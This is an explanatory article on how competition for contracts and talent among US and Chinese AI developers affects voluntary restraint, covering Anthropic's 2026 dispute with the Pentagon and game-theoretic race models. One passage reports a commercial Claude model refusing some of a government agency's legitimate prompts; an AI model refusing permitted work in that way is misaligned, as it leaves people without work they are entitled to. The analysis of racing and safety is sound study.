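# Competition for AI talent and government contracts among US and Chinese developers, and its effect on voluntary restraint

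## The companies, the contracts and the dispute of early 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, sometimes practice voluntary restraint, which means accepting limits that no law imposes on them. A company may forbid its customers to use a model for certain kinds of surveillance, or promise not to train a stronger model until it has safeguards ready. These limits last only as long as the company is willing to keep them while competing with rivals for customers, government contracts and researchers.

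In early 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to give up two of its limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and within about a week the department had moved to shut the company out of defence work. Anthropic then sued, which put much of the private correspondence into court records, so readers can follow the dispute almost day by day.

### The developers

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. Their main Chinese counterparts are large internet companies and start-ups. Alibaba, the online retailer, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models. Among the start-ups, DeepSeek grew out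 of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes Kimi. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer has little control over how people use them.

### Two kinds of restraint

A use restriction is a term in a contract, licence or usage policy that forbids customers from using a model in certain ways. For example, Anthropic's terms for the US military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A development commitment is a developer's promise to delay, pause or safeguard its own training or release of models under stated conditions. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind.

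The dispute with the Pentagon was about use restrictions, which competition affects differently from commitments to limit development. A company that restricts use loses customers who want the forbidden use to any competitor willing to sell without the restriction. If a company pauses development, every rival gains on it, whether or not any customer objects to the pause. A customer can also break a use restriction without the developer finding out, whereas only the developer can break its own development commitment.

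### How a military AI contract works

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Axios reported xAI's announcement the same day in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). OpenAI had won its award in June. The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to work through a series of steps instead of answering one question.

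A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it commits the government to very little. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award, reproduced in the contracts database HigherGov, gives a value of $200,000,000, of which $1,999,998, or about one per cent, was obligated (legally committed) at signing. Breaking Defense (2025) also noted the small obligated sum. HigherGov lists Anthropic's agreement as worth "up to $1,999,998". Unless the Pentagon commits more, a company with a "$200 million contract" may receive only about $2 million.

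The legal form is also unusual. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a flexible but binding agreement that lets the Pentagon fund research and prototypes outside some of the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. More of the terms can therefore be negotiated, including how the customer may use the product.

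Much of the military's most sensitive work happens on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. A developer usually reaches them through a contractor that already has access. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed. From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security users that can, for example, analyse documents marked "Top Secret".

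The developer controls little after that. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's part ends when it hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor. It cannot see the prompts that military users type, alter the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Cloud providers and the department test each new version themselves before anyone uses it operationally.

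So any restriction on use depends entirely on the usage policy. For military work, the court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Such policies were a normal part of the terms in 2025. OpenAI, announcing its own award, wrote that all use cases "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". Anthropic's policy was looser for the military than for commercial customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

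Separately from any contract terms, a model can refuse a request because its developer trained it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The episode later came up in the litigation as evidence against the company, though the court found no sign that the agency had considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

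### What law and policy already said

The Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. The law had gaps on the two subjects that concerned Anthropic.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main text on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department has since updated it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the original version defined an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets without further human input. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers and commanders to leave room for human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many new autonomous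 weapons before development and again before fielding.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive has detailed protocols for guided missiles and drones but does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. The executive branch can rewrite the directive because it is a policy, not a statute. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. By then the directive's definitions had become part of the dispute with Anthropic, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted. A supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" has no say in revisions to the directive, while a supplier with its own written restriction keeps it until both parties agree to a change.

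Domestic surveillance is subject to firmer law. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally require a warrant or a court order before the government searches Americans' property or intercepts their communications. But agencies have treated data bought from commercial brokers as outside those rules. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He added that the intelligence agencies acknowledge the privacy problem and that members of Congress from both parties object to the practice.

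Amodei argued that AI changes what the government can learn from the data it buys. One person's location record or browsing history is of limited use on its own, and an agency has a limited number of analysts to combine such records. A capable model can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. If he is right, a contract term that permits every lawful use also permits mass surveillance, as long as the government buys the data rather than seizing it.

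### The dispute, autumn 2025 to March 2026

By autumn 2025 the military had been using Claude for about a year, and the Pentagon had apparently found nothing alarming in the terms. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both restrictions were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began when the Pentagon sought to deploy Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction first. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about the remaining two.

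On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, turned the demand into general policy. In a strategy memorandum, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, and no higher standard specific to AI. Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he told programme managers to design systems so that they could swap components quickly, which makes it easier for the department to change suppliers.

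Both sides then argued in public while continuing to negotiate in private. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject on 12 February. Michael complained to the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then keep it from doing the department's work.

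On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, and it excludes them from specified government systems and contracts. Alternatively, he said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

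Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and that the two threats contradicted each other because one implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential. He offered to help the military move to another provider if the department preferred one.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban the president had not mentioned. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government,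 suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week.

The contract was the smaller part of Anthropic's loss. Its ceiling was $200 million, and Amodei says the company had already given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity extended far beyond the contract to every private customer that also sold to the military. The court observed that a firm that used Claude only to answer customer complaints could not have remained a defence contractor.

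The formal papers were narrower than the posts. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters with the previous day's date, each under a different law, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief:

- Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, the secretary can keep a supplier out of procurements for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command. Congress had in mind the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system.
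- 41 U.S.C. § 4713 comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. A supplier that receives notice of exclusion has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for a review, and Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported that Anthropic did so on 9 March.

No administration had ever designated an American company in this way. But on the morning the letters arrived, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here", so the talks had evidently not broken down as completely as the announcements suggested.

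On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The same day, Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would go to court. He read the designation as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, which would leave the vast majority of customers unaffected. The district court in California rejected one of the two designations in August, and the Washington appeals court upheld the other in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

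### What each side gave as its reason

The Pentagon's main argument was about who has authority over the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump said the company wanted the armed forces to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. On this view, the law limits what the military may do, and elected leaders make decisions within those limits. A private company should not add conditions, even sensible ones, because nobody elected it.

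Michael added a second argument in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, the main document behind the designation. He called the model a "black box" in the control of a hostile party, and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law, asked for an "approval role" in operations and took the dispute to the press, and when its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude in a live operation.

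Some of this looks weak against the record. A deployed model is a fixed copy that Anthropic cannot access, and the government has since conceded that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other model of its kind. A supplier could in principle train the next version differently, but the department would test that version before using it. The complaint about a live operation originated in a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use in question.

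The "approval role" is harder to dismiss. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to wait for a supplier's permission. The Pentagon's refusal to accept that is understandable.

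Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. Amodei wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, but that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day. He had offered joint research to make the systems more dependable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, arguing that it is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. He also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

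In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented both restrictions as conclusions about how the models behave, not as "second-guessing" the department's expertise. That describes the weapons restriction well, since a more reliable Claude would answer the objection to autonomous weapons. But a more reliable Claude would also make mass surveillance easier, so the description fits the surveillance restriction badly. On surveillance, Anthropic was asking the government to accept a limit that Congress had not enacted, and Hegseth's complaint about authority has more force there than it does against a supplier who warns that its product will fail.

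Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose another contractor. Amodei wrote that this choice was the department's prerogative, and the company sued over the penalties, not over losing the customer.

### Where American and Chinese companies compete

No Chinese developer was a candidate to take over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. The July 2025 awards went to what the CDAO called "leading U.S. frontier AI companies", and the Pentagon keeps a list of what it calls Chinese Military Companies. Amodei noted that Anthropic had cut off some of the firms on that list. China's armed forces buy from Chinese suppliers. So when one American developer turns down military work, its replacement comes from the same small group of American firms.

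The two countries' companies do compete in other markets. A business in Brazil or Indonesia can choose between Claude and Qwen, and a programmer can pay for an American service or download an open-weight Chinese model. Researchers can also move between the two countries' companies where visas and employment contracts allow. An engineer who trained in Beijing, for example, may choose between offers from OpenAI and ByteDance.

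China therefore entered the Pentagon dispute indirectly, as a reason to move quickly. Hegseth's January memorandum does not name China, but he wrote of a lead over "our adversaries" and of a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Amodei also believed in the rivalry. He opened his refusal by saying that the United States must use AI to defeat its autocratic adversaries, and he cited the revenue Anthropic had lost from Chinese-linked customers as proof that it had acted on that belief.

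## The case that rivals undo one company's restraint

Hegseth was bargaining when he told Amodei in February 2026 that the Pentagon had other vendors, but his remark also contains the most serious argument against voluntary restraint. If another company will supply what Anthropic refuses to, the military gets an unrestricted model anyway, Anthropic loses a customer, and the people it wanted to protect are no safer.

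One lost sale may also lead to others. Frontier models are expensive to build, and a developer with less revenue can buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, so its next model is likely to be worse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why such losses grow over time. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Developers also use their own models to write code, so a good model today speeds up work on the next one. Switching is difficult for customers who have built a model into their daily work, so a lost customer is hard to win back.

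A company that falls behind in this way also loses influence. Governments have less reason to consult it, and other developers have less reason to copy its policies. It has no say in how its former customer uses a rival's model. On this view, a cautious company does more good by taking the contract, staying at the frontier and arguing for rules that bind everyone.

The same reasoning applies to development commitments. If a company pauses and the rivals that gain on it are less careful, they may build the dangerous system instead. Most formal work on the subject is about this second problem, where companies race each other.

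### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers on AI races still cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer of them.

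The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team that builds a working AI gets 1. If a rival builds one, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Call the difference between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Just under that level, the rival's expected payoff is almost s − Δ. If the rival accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival gets s(1 − e). So the rival has no reason to overtake as long as

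s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors state this result without the intermediate step, which follows from their payoffs.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). If the teams mind losing more and enmity rises to 1, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, even though the technology is the same.

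Suppose the leader in the first case decides on principle to raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. The rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind, so it overtakes. The leader's extra caution therefore loses it the race and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to about 70 per cent.

Under the same rules, the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent if the leader commits to complete safety and keeps to it even when it is losing, a result the paper does not discuss. The rival can then win by cutting its own safety only to just under 0.8. With these numbers, any fixed commitment above 0.6 makes the world safer than the ordinary race does, while a commitment between 0.4 and 0.6 makes it more dangerous. This depends on there being only two teams, because a third team close behind the rival would start a new race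 between those two, and their safety levels would fall again.

More teams usually raise the risk of disaster in the original model too, because the capability gap between the top two teams shrinks. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two fully informed teams and 83 per cent for five. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take large risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

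In the model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities surprisingly raises the risk of disaster. With the same parameter values, two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster when neither knows its own or the other's capability, and a 67 per cent chance when each knows both. A team that cannot tell who is ahead chooses a middling level of safety, but when everyone can see that the race is close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

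The payoff of 0 after a disaster is a strong assumption. It means that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes explicit in restating the model. That may be true if a developer loses control of a very powerful system. It is much less true of domestic surveillance, since a company that sells surveillance tools is not the main victim of their use. Such a company therefore has less selfish reason to hold back than a team in the race.

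### The same argument for a contract

A military contract also differs from a race because the customer can simply choose another supplier. The following inequality is this reference's own simplification, not a published result. A company keeps a limit if

(1 − q)B + G > V + P.

Here q is the chance that a rival supplies what the company has refused. B is the value the company places on preventing the use, G is what it gains in staff and customers by refusing, V is the value of the contract, and P is any penalty the customer imposes. The company prevents the use only if no rival replaces it, so B is weighted by 1 − q.

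In an invented example, B is 1,000, V is 200, P is 300 and G is 0. If q is 0.9, the left side is 100 and the right side is 500, so the company gives up the limit. If q is 0.3, the left side is 700 and the company keeps it. The two sides are equal when q is 0.5. Without the penalty, the company would keep its limit until q reached 0.8. A customer that can punish a refusal can therefore make a company give up a limit it would have kept if it only stood to lose the contract.

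At the February meeting, Hegseth indicated to Anthropic that q was high by mentioning the other vendors, and he raised P by threatening the supply chain designation. Anthropic still refused. It may have expected the Pentagon to have trouble replacing Claude, or hoped that its stand would win over staff and customers.

The company may also have had a reason for its restraint that the inequality omits. Someone who refuses to drive the getaway car in a robbery does not usually agree once he hears that another driver is available, because he objects to taking part. A company can likewise object to building a surveillance system itself, and that objection is just as strong at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.3. The argument that a rival will do the work anyway applies only to limits that a company keeps because of their results.

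The chance of replacement also depends on what the companies expect of each other. Suppose several suppliers all have the values in the example. If each expects the others to accept the contract, each puts q at 0.9 and accepts, so the expectation comes true. The same happens if each expects the others to refuse, because each then puts q at 0.3 and refuses. So "someone else will do it" can be an accurate prediction even when every company would rather that nobody did it.

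### What makes it easier to hold back together

Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has an incentive not to, given what it expects the others to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then working at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They used "cooperation" to mean that companies maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, while remaining free to compete on everything else.

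They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** developers have confidence that the others will do their part.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates while others do not loses only a little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that breaks ranks while others cooperate gains only a little.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

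In the Pentagon dispute, most of these factors worked against restraint. Anthropic had a lot to lose because the penalty extended well beyond the contract. A rival that accepted "all lawful uses" could gain a customer with a very large budget. The risk shared among developers was small, since a company that supplied the military without Anthropic's two limits would not necessarily suffer from what the military did with the model.

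Commitments to slow development differ. Breaking them could do great harm to every company, because a catastrophe might destroy the cautious company along with the careless one. But the advantage of breaking them could also be very large if the first company to build a much stronger model can keep its lead. The five factors therefore do not make one kind of restraint easier than the other in general.

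Askell and her co-authors also asked why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for a larger share of the harm they cause. In 2019, these pressures were weaker for AI companies. Buyers could not easily judge whether a model was safe, and much of the harm would fall on people who had not bought it.

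Askell and colleagues meant their analysis as a pessimistic case. They treated companies as if only profit motivated them, which they did not believe, and they assumed at least a moderate advantage for whoever moves first. Many markets have no such advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research, avoid its mistakes and wait until they know what the regulators want.

### If coming second is still worth something

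In the 2013 model the race ends when one team wins, but in the actual market several companies sell competing models and customers can switch between them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model in which arriving early only improves a company's chances. Three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

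The three laboratories still race, each spending half its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule binding all three would lower it to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory slows to the pace set by that rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Restraint by one laboratory therefore achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves 28 to 30 per cent of the reduction from an equally mild common rule.

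Most of the 18-percentage-point fall in risk from one laboratory's restraint comes from how Gan divides up the danger, so these figures contradict the view that rivals undo restraint less than they first appear to. Each of three laboratories working at the same pace contributes one third of the total hazard, and when one almost stops, its third almost disappears. Even if its rivals did not slow down at all, the formula would put the chance of catastrophe at about 61 per cent, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

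Each laboratory in the model also keeps its own computing power, whatever the others do. If customers, researchers or chips moved from the cautious laboratory to its rivals, the rivals would speed up and some of the improvement would disappear. People who believe in replacement expect this movement.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until the laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. No strength of competition would make them spend that much on research if the starting risk were below about 12 per cent.

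Economists disagree on how rivals react to one company's restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's account of that work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should slow down too when one firm credibly commits to caution, which may leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the reaction to a small step toward restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

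The cautious company's promise must be credible, because a rival has no reason to relax if it expects the company to break that promise at the first sign of trouble. The same is true in the two-team race, where the leader's commitment to complete safety reduces the danger only if the leader doesn't start cutting corners again when its rival catches up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that as the number of firms grows, they shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive may therefore be sincere in warning about AI while building it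 as fast as possible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) presents a two-player model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. It argues that it is rational for a country to dismantle its safeguards if it sees coming second as an infinite loss. That conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts the premise, because no finite danger can outweigh an infinite loss. But this is a good reason to question the premise, particularly for companies, which often come second in a market and survive.

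### If products and reputations differ

The contract inequality also assumes that the replacement is as good as the original. A rival may deliver a weaker model, deliver it a year later or insist on some limits of its own. The refusal then prevents part of the use even though the rival gets the contract. It is therefore more accurate to treat 1 − q as the share of the use that the refusal prevents than as the chance of preventing all of it.

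Choi and his co-authors examined another way that similar products affect safety. In their model, two companies can release an AI system immediately or test it for a period first. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market, though not all of it, and either company can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. The more alike the two technologies are, the more likely both companies are to release too early. This is because a company whose own system is safe then has more reason to expect that its rival's is safe too, and so has more to gain by releasing first.

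But when two systems are nearly the same, companies can also choose to wait, because each can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. When laboratory testing reveals little, each would rather have its rival test the technology on the public first. Choi and colleagues found that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the companies go from releasing too early to holding back, hoping the other will go first. If the risk is higher still, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. A company's restraint may therefore be an attempt to learn from a less cautious rival while that rival takes the risk.

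The 2013 race and the simplest version of the contract problem, where G is 0, both leave out reputation. *Trust or Check* (2026) describes a game in which users deal with the same developer many times and use its past performance to decide whether to trust it. A developer that saves money by making an unsafe system can lose users later. This gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, as long as users can see the harm.

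That reason applies much better to safety than to use restrictions. A hospital that buys a model wants it to be reliable, so being careful helps a developer sell to it. A government agency that wants to carry out mass surveillance sees a ban on surveillance as a defect in the product. A company known for enforcing such bans will be less attractive to that agency, even if other customers and its own staff admire it. Whether their admiration is worth more than the contract depends on the size of G, which a theoretical model can't determine.

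### If the companies can react to each other

The most important change to the 2013 model is to let the race go on for a long time, so each company can see what the other does and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms run a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they keep level with it, which the paper calls pacing, they run no risk.

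The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down, either together with its rival or alone. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms slow to the speed of safety progress, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival.

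If the danger is below the lower of two thresholds, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would do better by racing. Above the higher threshold, permanent racing is unstable, because even a firm with a reckless rival gains by slowing down for a while. Between the two, either outcome is possible, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to follow.

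In one of their numerical examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which makes the two amounts 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. If a firm has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Slowing down alone would lose it only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make it race. If the rival were willing to slow down after catching up, slowing down would be the better choice for the leader.

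This result is much more hopeful than the 2013 model's, but it requires firms to notice quickly when a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model internally and releasing it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build in secret before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, more information increased the danger. The two results are compatible because firms use the information differently. Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. In a long race, a firm can promise to slow down as long as its rival does, and check whether the rival has slowed down. Secrecy makes such a promise much harder to rely on.

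*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) used a repeated race game in which risky moves bring faster progress but also build up risk for the player who makes them. It reports that players played less safely when they were behind. If real companies behave the same way, a cautious leader has most to fear from a rival that is losing, and a company that slows down enough to lose its lead may find it harder to stay cautious.

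The hopeful results also depend on competition lasting long enough for a firm's punishment of a rival that abandons restraint to matter. Askell and her co-authors noted that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game that companies play once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate. If a few months' lead were enough to settle who dominates the industry, a company would discover a rival's secret model too late to respond.

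## The case that restraint wins customers and imitators

Anthropic's leaders are more hopeful about competition. They argue that a careful company wins trust, staff and sales, and that its rivals then adopt its standards to avoid losing out. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasts it with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. In terms of the contract inequality, he expects G, what a company gains by refusing, to offset much of what it loses through restraint. He also expects rivals to change, which would lower q, the chance that one of them supplies what the careful company has refused.

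### The argument

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, contains Amodei's fullest account of the idea. His main example was interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. Anthropic paid a team to do it for three or four years although it had no commercial use. Some researchers joined the company because of this work, and Amodei asked them to explain that to the companies they had turned down. Other companies soon had interpretability teams too. He thought that the work had inspired some rivals, and that others didn't want to look less responsible than Anthropic.

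Once rivals copy a practice, the first company no longer stands out for it. Amodei accepted this and said Anthropic would then have to find something new. He added that it doesn't matter who wins as long as everyone copies everyone else's good practices. That would be correct in the 2013 race model, where the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is.

But a company wins customers by being more careful only while its rivals are less careful. If every developer had refused to help with mass surveillance, nobody would have had a reason to switch to Claude over it. So the commercial reward goes mainly to the first company to show restraint, and it shrinks as rivals copy that company.

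The argument also gives people who are afraid of AI a reason to build it. Amodei said that it is unproductive to argue with a boss who has a different vision, and that rivals respond much more to a company that does the same thing better. For that to work, the company has to be successful enough for rivals to notice, so it must train models about as strong as theirs. If they don't copy its precautions, the main result is one more company in the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding companies increases speed and reduces safety.

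Dario Amodei told Fortune that he had found "synergies" between safety research and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". His sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The company also made the idea one of its official values. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls safe and reliable systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

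Restraint plausibly wins corporate buyers, who suffer when a model is unreliable. The general public seems harder to win over. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers, but also cited a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good. A company that keeps warning about its own product may add to that distrust.

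Anthropic's first big act of restraint did not win it sales or imitators. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began anyway. Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences but had set the company's culture.

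### The spread of safety frameworks

The best evidence of copying comes from safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Amodei described it to a meeting of governments in Britain that November (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

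The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. At each level, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train a stronger one until certain safeguards were in place.

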